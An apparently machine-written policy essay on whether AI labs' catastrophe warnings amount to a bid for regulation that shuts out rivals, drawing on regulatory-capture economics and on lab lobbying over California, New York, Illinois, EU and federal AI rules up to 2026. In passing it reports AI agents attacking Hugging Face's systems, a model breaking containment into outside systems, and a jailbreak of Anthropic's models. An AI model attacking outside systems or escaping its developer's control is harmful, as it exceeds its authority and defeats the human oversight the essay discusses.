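Suppose a safety law costs each company $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 20% for one with $50 million. If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing. A company just above that threshold still pays about 2% of its revenue, roughly a hundred times the share that the $50 billion company pays.

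The real cost could be much higher than $10 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. Nobody has proposed a law that requires every company to spend that much, and a smaller company would presumably need fewer evaluators. But the argument that the warnings are a bid for rules rivals cannot meet depends heavily on what those rules would require.

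| Annual revenue | Share taken by a $10 million cost | Share taken by a $200 million cost | Exempt under a $500 million threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 400% | Yes |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | 40% | No |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 4% | No |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.4% | No |

A cost of 2% would rarely close a company already raising billions of dollars for chips, though 40% might. A critic who calls audits a moat therefore needs to estimate what audits would cost and name the companies that couldn't afford them.

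### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that he had expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but found that some were afraid he would succeed.

He illustrated this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The bootleggers don't have to give their own reason in public because the Baptists already supply one.

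The fact that a bootlegger profits from a Baptist's campaign doesn't show that the Baptist is insincere or that alcohol is harmless. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's theory to AI and grants that many safety advocates are sincere. It says that their alliances with companies need not be cynical, but objects that the resulting rules tend to burden smaller firms anyway.

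In AI, the same person can also both believe a warning and benefit from it. Amodei may sincerely fear that AI will escape human control and also lead a company that would gain from the rules he recommends. If so, the evidence that lab staff mean what they say, including the money that Kokotajlo risked, refutes only the claim that nobody at the labs believes the warnings, and the warnings could still be a bid for rules that rivals cannot meet.

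Several laws might reduce the same danger but cost some companies more than others. A sincerely worried executive may find the law that suits his company the most convincing without noticing why. Outsiders can therefore learn more from the rules he favours than from how worried he seems.

### Companies that condemn their own products

In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta said was too dangerous for the environment. The company had once held the patent on the pesticide and been its only seller.

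In *For Safety or Profit?* (2020), Rebecca Perlman investigated why a company would want its own product banned. When a patent expires, other firms can sell cheap copies. If regulators then ban the product, the copies disappear too, and farmers have to buy something newer, which may still be under patent. In her summary of the research, Perlman describes the motive as "less altruistic than strategic".

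Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019) describes a study of changes from 1996 to 2015 in the amount of pesticide residue that American law allows on food. Companies' financial interests explained a significant part of those changes, even after the study accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. The study also found that companies had petitioned regulators for stricter limits on their own less profitable products.

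Congressional testimony showed a similar pattern across the system as a whole. In *How Precaution Begets Bias*, a chapter of her later book, Perlman (2023) concludes that companies with new products were a major force behind the requirement that regulators re-examine old pesticides. Makers of generic copies opposed the requirement. She attributes the results to the companies' superior information, not their political power. If regulators remove a product whenever they lack proof of its safety, its original maker can help get it banned by withholding data.

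The same tactic was rare among drug companies. According to Winslett's (2024) review of Rebecca Perlman's *Regulating Risk*, the US Food and Drug Administration had received about 200 requests since 2000 to decide whether a drug's maker had withdrawn it because it was unsafe or ineffective. Companies behaved as Perlman's theory predicts in nine of those cases, fewer than 5%, and got the decision they wanted in three. Perlman accepts that fear for their reputation is one reason companies hold back. The tactic was more common with pesticides, where harm is harder to trace to a particular product and regulators depend more on the manufacturers.

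Winslett mainly criticises Perlman for not comparing her explanation closely enough with others, which leaves it unclear how much of the regulation her explanation accounts for. Old pesticides may also be more dangerous in ways that Perlman's measures of safety missed. Still, her work is good evidence that a company will sometimes publicise the dangers of its own invention because it expects to profit. We therefore can't assume that every such warning hurts the company that gives it.

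The tactic made sense for pesticide makers because competitors were selling copies of their products, the makers had more profitable replacements ready, and the regulator relied on them for data. AI labs also know more about their products than any regulator does, but their older models are not much like off-patent pesticides. Rivals can't legally sell copies of an old version of Claude, although Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of copying the model. If Anthropic wants customers to move to a newer version, it can switch the old one off.

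Openly released models, which anyone can download and run, are a better match for the generic copies because they are cheap and compete directly with what the labs sell. The American Conservative reported that Hugging Face turned to GLM, an open Chinese model, to investigate the July 2026 attack on its systems because Claude's safeguards stopped Claude from helping.

The labs' warnings differ from Syngenta's, however. Syngenta condemned a product that it no longer sold exclusively. Anthropic gave its most alarming account of a model's abilities when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that it later sold, and OpenAI reported faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before it had made any money from the model. A lab copying the pesticide makers would call its new models safe and open models dangerous.

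A warning about a lab's newest model could still hurt open competitors later. Suppose a law says that any model able to break into computer networks must have filters that block misuse. A lab that runs its model on its own computers can maintain those filters, but a developer that lets people download its model can't, because users can remove them. Once open models become equally capable, the law would almost amount to a ban on them. This is the most plausible way for open models to end up in the position of the off-patent pesticide. The law would also be a reasonable response if the ability really were dangerous.

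### The accusation against the labs

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, used Yandle's theory against the labs in June 2023. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he said the bootleggers were the chief executives who would make more money if the government shielded a small group of approved AI companies from start-ups and open models. That October, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open models.

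In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. In September 2026, after leaving the post, he attacked Amodei's call for a slower pace. In remarks quoted in Townhall, he told the labs to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended" so that they could form a cartel. He also disputed that METR, which Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, was independent.

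Andreessen, Ng and Sacks are open to the same questions about motive that they raise about the labs, because all three have invested in start-ups, which tend to gain from lighter regulation. Whether their accusation is right therefore depends on the economics.

Amodei wants the government to require transparency and outside audits, but Erick Erickson, the conservative columnist who quoted Sacks in Townhall, says Amodei leaves out product liability, which would make developers pay for the harm their products cause. He argues that an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can absorb, while liability "scales with what a product does", so a company with many customers has more to lose from it. Erickson discloses that he asked Claude to assemble the argument and that it wrote nearly all of the column.

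His distinction is useful because it gives readers something to check, but it is less clear-cut than he suggests. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing when people use it, but under a strict liability law it might have to pay when they misuse it. Liability could then hurt open developers more than Anthropic. But a start-up with almost no money can't pay a large judgment, so the threat of one may not change what it does.

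### Coordinated slowing as a cartel

American antitrust law forbids cartels, in which competitors agree to limit what they produce or to keep prices high. Amodei has therefore asked the government to mediate when labs discuss how fast each should go, and to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety.

The American Conservative compares this to the early 1930s, when Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices up with the government's help. His plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency. The magazine also points to American railways, which once lobbied for a law requiring them to publish their rates. Individual companies had been undercutting the others with secret discounts, and publishing the rates exposed anyone who cheated. By this analogy, embedded evaluators would expose any AI lab that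 cheated.

The magazine adds that the labs have a financial motive, because they lose money and spend enormous sums to keep up with each other. Suppose two labs each spend $20 billion a year on training to stay level. If both cut this to $15 billion, each saves $5 billion without losing customers to the other, but neither can safely make the cut alone.

People who worry about safety describe the same trap, but with caution as the thing that loses a lab ground to its rivals if it acts alone. Any agreement to slow down needs a common limit, a way to catch cheats and some protection from antitrust law, whether its purpose is profit or safety. The request for a waiver is therefore weak evidence of the labs' purpose, and the terms of the agreement would be better evidence. A safety agreement need not mention prices or customers, and it can specify which tests a lab must pass before speeding up.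 It can also let officials attend the meetings and publish what the labs agree.

The objection to a waiver comes from liberals as well as conservatives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the liberal *Washington Monthly*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but propose their own way to organise safety talks. Customers could lose out if the labs stop competing. The R Street Institute cites research showing that the price of using generative AI, adjusted for quality, has fallen by about 80% since 2023. That fall also suggests that if the labs' warnings were meant to protect them from competition, the warnings had little effect.

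### Thresholds, rich rivals and who has to stop first

Defenders of the labs answer that the proposed rules would not affect small companies. Amodei wrote in September that regulation should target "all US frontier AI companies", which would exclude a start-up that builds an application on somebody else's model. Erickson imagines an approval process that depends on the size of a model, which Anthropic would pass and start-ups would fail. But a start-up with a smaller model would need approval only when it tried to catch up with the leaders, so the rule would protect the leaders from ambitious newcomers and have little effect on most other companies.

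An AI law's exemption for small companies might come from legislators who want to help local start-ups, so it doesn't prove that a lab had good intentions. Stigler noticed that politicians tend to give small firms better terms. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. An exemption counts in a lab's favour only if the lab asked for it, or could have opposed it and didn't.

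The labs' most important rivals are also too rich for compliance costs to drive out. Erickson reports that Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 through 2025. A $200 million compliance bill would be about 0.3% of Meta's profit. Higher fixed costs help a company only if they remove a competitor, so audits would not give the labs an advantage over Meta or Google. Anthropic could gain against Meta only from rules about what Meta may release, especially whether it may release open models.

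The remaining reply, that limits on AI development bind the leader first, is true of some kinds of limit but not others. Erickson puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If the law forbids anyone to go beyond the leaders' present level, the open developers catch up in four months. If it makes only the leaders halve their speed, the open developers catch up in eight. But if everyone has to halve their speed, nobody catches up, and the open developers need eight months instead of four to reach the leaders' present level. The leaders could then charge for their advantage for twice as long.

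Amodei asks for limits on the rate of progress, and he wants them to cover foreign competitors eventually. A company trying to preserve its lead would ask for that, but so would someone who fears an uncontrolled race, because a limit that leaves out China wouldn't stop the race.

### What the moat reading predicts

Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, proposed a way to test accusations of this kind. If a rule isn't a plausible way to raise rivals' costs and earn monopoly profits, one can rule out that motive for supporting it. The test doesn't show whether the rule is good or bad, since a regulation that helps a group of producers can also help consumers.

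Applied to AI, their approach yields predictions about what a lab will support if it mainly wants protection from competitors.

| Feature of the rule | What a lab seeking a moat would prefer | What would count against the moat reading |
|---|---|---|
| Type of cost | Audits, licences and reports that cost about the same for every company | Liability or fees that grow with sales |
| Coverage | A threshold low enough to catch growing rivals | A threshold that leaves them out until they reach the frontier |
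| Strictness | Practices the lab already follows | Duties that would force the lab to change |
| Open models | Safeguards that downloadable models cannot keep | Rules that depend on how dangerous each model proves in tests |
| Pace | The same speed limit for everyone | A ceiling that stops the leader first |
| Talks between labs | Broad, private exemptions from antitrust law | Narrow exemptions, with officials present and published results |

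Some of these predictions are better tests than others. A lab that sincerely believes in certain precautions will probably have adopted them already and will recommend them to everyone else, so its support for a law that copies its own practices fits both explanations. Support for strict rules on open models is ambiguous too, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and someone frightened by that might want such rules without having a commercial interest in them.

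The clearest evidence against the moat reading would be a lab supporting a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, while the reading would be best supported by a lab that praises a bill in public but asks legislators to lower the threshold or remove liability. A general endorsement is easy to give and pleases the public, so the amendments a lab requests are better evidence of its motives. Self-interest would also explain opposition to regulation if Meta objected only to the parts of a bill that restrict open models, or if an investor in start-ups opposed every version however high the threshold.

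## What the companies asked for when rules were being written

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license any AI project above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety rules. This comes closer than any other public request by a lab leader to what we would expect if the warnings were meant to keep out competitors, because companies that couldn't get a licence would be barred from building the most capable systems.

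OpenAI took a different position in Europe, where it lobbied officials to soften the EU's AI Act, *Time* magazine reported in June 2023. In a paper sent to them in September 2022, it argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself high-risk, a label that would have brought strict duties. In May 2023 Altman also said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, though he took this back within days. The final Act gave general-purpose models separate duties instead of treating them all as high-risk, with extra duties for models trained using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

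If OpenAI had wanted to shut out competitors, it would have had reason to welcome the stricter version, since it could afford to comply more easily than most of them. Altman risked much less by proposing licensing, because no bill existed and he didn't have to say how hard the tests would be. He also told the senators that the rules should spare smaller companies. Once legislators had written a text that might bind OpenAI, the company asked for weaker requirements.

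### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over a catastrophe. The bill would also have put duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS.

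The bill's cost threshold left out nearly all start-ups. Meta objected that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models. OpenAI opposed it too, although discouraging open models could have helped OpenAI at Meta's expense. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author that the law would slow innovation and drive talented people out of California, and that Congress should set the rules instead.

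In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to amend the bill by limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred and dropping a proposed new agency. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes Amodei's argument from this dispute that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

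Anthropic's amendments made the bill cheaper to comply with for every company it covered, including Anthropic's rivals. They also left developers liable for catastrophes, which a company protecting its market position would have tried to change. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear, so an early law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. This explanation is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to delay regulation could have given it too.

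SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it and suggested that later laws should require more detail about testing. It also warned that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations might miss some powerful models. Afterwards Anthropic asked Congress to write similar practices into federal law. The company already published most of what SB 53 requires, so it gave up little by endorsing the law, and the endorsement is consistent with any view of its motives.

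OpenAI asked Newsom to count a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had joined the EU's code of practice for AI or agreed to safety testing with the federal government. OpenAI had done both, while Meta had refused to sign the European code a month earlier, so the change would have saved OpenAI some work that Meta still had to do. This is a small example of the favouritism that critics suspect, but the company hurt would have been one of the world's richest rather than a start-up.

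### Prior approval, state law and liability

Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that it would be "disastrous" if companies needed government approval before releasing a model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had recently come close to matching the American leaders. If Altman had wanted licences as protection from competitors, he would have had more reason to ask for them in 2025 than in 2023. His reversal is good evidence against that motive, although it also makes his earlier testimony look less like a firm conviction.

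The labs disagreed about whether Congress should override state AI laws, which is known as pre-emption. OpenAI asked the White House for pre-emption in March 2025 and offered voluntary cooperation with federal testers in return. The House of Representatives then passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a national transparency standard, Quartz reported in *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

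Pre-emption without any federal rules is close to the opposite of a moat, because it helps start-ups at least as much as it helps OpenAI. A start-up with one lawyer would find fifty sets of state rules harder to follow than OpenAI would. Some members of Congress still support pre-emption. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) describes a 269-page draft from two House members, one from each party, that would override state AI laws for three years.

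New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. In June of that year Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained that its fines might endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored it, replied that the law was not meant to apply to them. By June 2026 Amodei was listing RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass, along with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315.

Another Illinois bill divided the labs more sharply. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would protect developers from liability for catastrophes if they had published safety reports and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so smaller developers would remain fully liable. Anthropic opposed it and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill would reduce OpenAI's liability for the kind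 of disaster its chief executive had warned about.

Legislators sometimes offer protection from lawsuits in exchange for audits. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some claims. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state. Suppose certification costs a lab $10 million a year but removes a 1% yearly chance of a $5 billion judgment, an expected loss of $50 million a year. The lab would gain financially from being audited, so a lab's support for audits means little until one knows what it gets in return.

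OpenAI proposed its own national regime in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal described how the regime would override state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors it would depend on. On 9 September, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters. This went well beyond the voluntary cooperation of 2025. But a weak national law that overrides stronger state laws could still reduce OpenAI's duties.

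Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A rival can break the promise or never sign, so the accord gives the signers no protection from competitors.

### Anthropic's three proposals of 2026

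Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days after OpenAI's proposal. It then gave some members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework, which Politico revealed in October. On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation:

1. Labs assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and disclose serious incidents.
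2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators.
4. Labs wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. An agency sets safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities, and blocks models that do not meet them.

The three proposals differ on points that matter a great deal to a lab.

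| | June framework | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government could block a model | Significant risk of catastrophe, or missing or inadequate reports and evaluations | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | "Unacceptable risk", or capabilities that outrun the required safeguards |
| Who would decide | An agency or a court | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | An agency, after a defined process |
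| State laws | Overridden only where a strong federal law covers the same function | Some overridden, including rules on disclosure and outside evaluation | States free to go further in most areas |
| Civil liability | Complying with the law gives no immunity | State common law on liability remains | Complying with the law gives no protection |

The October draft was the weakest. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it covered only three dangers: a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The framework had listed automated AI research as a fourth. The draft also barred every other federal agency from suspending a model and let labs pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

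Specialists disagreed about how bad Anthropic's leaked draft bill was. In Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan calls it "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calls it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from that summer, because it gave regulators almost no power to write detailed rules and made an emergency shutdown harder. He thinks it gave auditors better access to information than the House bill did. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic feared what the government might do to it more than it feared a government too weak to control anyone.

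Anthropic had grounds for that fear. CNA reports that in June 2026 the US government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The government cited a jailbreak, a way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. FGS Global notes that Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and said that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new models. A company with that experience might want a judge to approve any future ban even if it took the dangers of AI seriously.

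Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the $1 billion threshold came from California law, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a bill unless it also limited state or federal regulators. He promised narrower wording on pre-emption. He also pointed out that labs would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the Hugging Face attack, but the government could not have blocked the model responsible without evidence that something far worse was imminent.

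The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted regulation to protect it from competitors, because a law that rarely lets the government block a model would do little to hold them back. It suggests a simpler kind of self-interest, in which Anthropic wanted rules that would be hard to enforce against it.

### Who the November principles would cover

Amodei writes that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", as quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The word "disproportionately" allows for some duties on other companies. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes his principles for regulation as covering companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no figures for the capability thresholds.

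Hot Air, a conservative site that is very hostile to Amodei, also quotes a critic who says Anthropic's sample legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Today's leading models use about a hundred times as many, and the laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. The critic is right that a 10²⁵ threshold would cover models well below the frontier. But the critic does not mention that Anthropic added a second condition in its June framework. A developer must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

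A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would therefore be exempt, even if it trained such a model. A new lab with no revenue would have to comply if it spent slightly more than $1 billion on research. A $10 million compliance bill would equal about 1% of that budget. If the lab needed an evaluation contract as large as Anthropic's $200 million-a-year deal with Accenture, the bill would be about 20%. Anthropic's threshold exempts small companies but could burden the few newcomers with enough money to compete with Anthropic.

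Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports this worry from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil. He says that regulating labs with large legal teams lets those labs write the rules and "close the club behind them". The rules would not apply to Argil today.

Amodei now answers the complaint that he favours audits because they let companies avoid paying for harm. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's review, he writes that AI companies should be responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that following an AI law should not protect them. He is defending existing fault-based liability, not asking for strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. Anthropic would risk more under his proposal than under the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported. But a lab with years of published safety procedures can prove it was careful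 more easily than a newcomer can.

He also rejects broad pre-emption and says a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". This is better for the states than the October draft, but it is only an essay, and Anthropic's lobbyists had circulated the weaker wording just weeks before. The next bill text they offer will be better evidence of the company's position.

### Who would have to wait

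Under the fourth principle, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety research would probably be exempt. The lab could still sell the model, and start-ups that build applications would be unaffected.

Whether this helps the leading lab depends on how legislators define "significantly greater capabilities", the phrase quoted by Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. They might compare a new model with the same lab's previous model or with the best model any lab has. Anthropic's own 14-day rule uses the second comparison, since it covers only models that advance the frontier.

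Suppose one lab trains a model 90 days before a rival trains an equally capable one. If labs must wait 90 days before using a new model for research, but only when it advances the frontier, the leader waits and the follower doesn't. Both can then start using their models on the same day, so the leader loses its head start. If the rule instead covers any model that improves on its maker's last one, both labs wait and the leader stays 90 days ahead. A company seeking a moat would want the second version. If Anthropic asks Congress for the first while it is in the lead, that would be strong evidence that it isn't seeking a moat.

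American law would not make Chinese labs wait. Stanton reports that Amodei wants to hold them back by other means, including limits on chip exports, blocks on remote access to data centres, and action against distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. These controls would make it safer for American labs to slow down. They would also weaken the makers of cheap open models that take customers from Anthropic, so Amodei's support for the controls fits both a safety motive and a commercial one.

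Some politicians think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes a ban or a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first. A ban would also hurt Anthropic more than any other measure under discussion.

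### Lobbying and election money

Political spending shows more clearly which companies want strict rules. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes most state regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. OpenAI says it is not responsible for the network.

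Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was about a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised by then. When Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York, Leading the Future campaigned against him and a committee backed by Anthropic's money supported him.

Meta put $65 million into politics and then, unusually, withdrew $25 million, according to a journalist quoted in Mowshowitz's second article on the bill. The remaining $40 million is twice Anthropic's gift. These sums come from different dates and mix money raised with money committed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the companies and investors who want lighter rules have spent more than Anthropic, which asks for stronger ones.

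Anthropic's $20 million gift was about 0.4% of its 2025 revenue. That is more than the company would spend if its support for regulation were only for show, but the gift would make as much sense for a lab that wanted to burden its rivals as for one that wanted a safer industry. Anthropic also lobbies on ordinary business matters. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 in a year promoting data centres in California.

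### Research on regulatory capture

Researchers who study the AI industry's influence have mostly found pressure for weaker rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in early 2024. Most feared that the industry would obtain weak regulation or none, and few feared the excessive regulation that Stigler's theory would suggest. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said companies influenced policy by shaping which issues legislators discussed, and in 13 they mentioned direct advocacy. Some pointed to companies' efforts in Europe to widen the exemption for open models and to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

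Most of the experts interviewed did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also warn that companies sometimes accuse others of capture for their own benefit, and cite statements by Andreessen and Altman. The interviews record informed opinion. They took place before the fight over SB 1047, and the researchers contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviews cannot show how often companies asked for stricter or weaker rules.

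*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) lists 27 ways companies can capture regulation and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The arguments that appeared most often alongside these instances were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. People normally use all three to argue for less regulation.

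Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. News articles over-represent open conflict, and a quiet request for a favorable threshold may never be reported. Their count includes violations of copyright and privacy law, which are not lobbying. They also group Anthropic and OpenAI with Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, so the totals can't show whether companies that warn of catastrophe behave differently from those that do not.

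Yew and Judge describe how safety work can hold off regulation. A lab might publish evaluations of its models, say that the science is still young, and persuade officials to rely on voluntary standards that the lab helped to write. In 2023 OpenAI advised the American government to concentrate on developing such evaluations. Yew and Judge do not claim that the evaluations are useless or that the labs are insincere. They analyse what the arguments can achieve and do not test whether officials changed their minds. Still, they show that a lab could benefit from its warnings without wanting burdensome rules, if alarm brings it trust and a place in the discussions where officials decide how much to require.

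### The record of each lab

The table lists the main cases. The warnings in the second column do not all date from the same year as the lobbying.

| Lab and measure | Public warning | What the lab asked for | Effect on small rivals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, licensing, 2023 | Altman signed the extinction statement | A licensing agency | Possibly large, though Altman wanted to spare them | No federal law |
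| OpenAI, EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Same | Fewer duties for general-purpose models | Lighter rules for them too | Separate duties for such models |
| OpenAI, SB 1047, 2024 | Same | Rejection | Almost none, given the $100 million threshold | Vetoed |
| Anthropic, SB 1047, 2024 | Amodei signed the statement | Weaker early enforcement, then cautious support | Almost none | Vetoed |
| Anthropic, SB 53, 2025 | Same | Passage, with more detail later | Small, since the main duties fall on large developers | Became law |
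| OpenAI, Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Altman had warned of existential risk | Protection from liability | They would keep full liability | Illinois passed a separate bill, SB 315 |
| Anthropic, federal draft, 2026 | Amodei's September essay | Evaluations, limited power to block, some pre-emption | Small, if the framework's size test applies | Under discussion |
| Anthropic, five principles, 2026 | Amodei's November essay | Power to block, embedded evaluators, a waiting period | Falls mainly on newcomers that reach the frontier | Proposal only |

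OpenAI's record mostly contradicts the view that it sought regulation to hold back competitors. Apart from Altman's testimony in 2023, it repeatedly asked for lighter requirements, even when a stricter rule would have hurt its competitors. Its conduct fits a company that wants to look responsible and avoid legal risk. Its call for mandatory rules in September 2026 may mark a real change, but OpenAI made it after an embarrassing attack by its own agents.

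Anthropic fits the moat reading better than OpenAI, since it supports regulation and usually recommends practices it already follows. But it opposed the liability shield in Illinois and the ten-year ban on state laws, both of which would have saved it money. Its October draft and its requests to weaken SB 1047 would have helped its rivals as well. The moat reading explains some of Anthropic's proposals but not the overall pattern.

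Google combines a mild version of the warnings with ordinary corporate lobbying. Hassabis signed the extinction statement, yet Google opposed SB 1047 and in 2025 asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier AI. It has not sought strict rules that might shut out competitors.

Meta's leaders rarely warn of catastrophe, so their opposition to regulation is at least consistent with what they say. That opposition goes beyond protecting open models, since Meta complained of legal uncertainty for developers in general when it refused to sign the European code in 2025.

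Musk has warned about AI longer than the others, and he publicly supported SB 1047 although it would have covered xAI. Few lab leaders have backed a bill that would bind their own company while most of the industry fought it. But xAI was then barely a year old and trying to catch up with OpenAI, so a law that slowed the leading companies might have suited him.

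## Whether the speakers believe it, and whether outsiders agree

Musk may have backed SB 1047 because he feared AI, because the bill suited xAI, or for both reasons. People who argue about lab warnings often fail to separate whether the speaker is sincere, whether the fear is well founded, and whether voicing it serves the speaker. A speaker can be sincere but mistaken, or can profit from a warning that is correct.

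The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that explanations of the labs' warnings as hype, distraction or regulatory capture are all "clearly false". He says that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried as the companies' own people, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

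Alexander is not a neutral judge. Mowshowitz writes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause in AI development. Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. But his arguments are easy to check, because most concern documents and surveys.

### What the leaders said early on

On 27 October 2013 Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, joined a discussion about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been warning about AI for more than a decade. Alexander notes that the record of the conversation runs to 62 pages and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed at the time. Amodei can't have been advertising Anthropic, which he would not found until 2021. But the discussion was about how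 an institute should do its work, so it is better evidence that he took the danger seriously than of how likely he thought it was.

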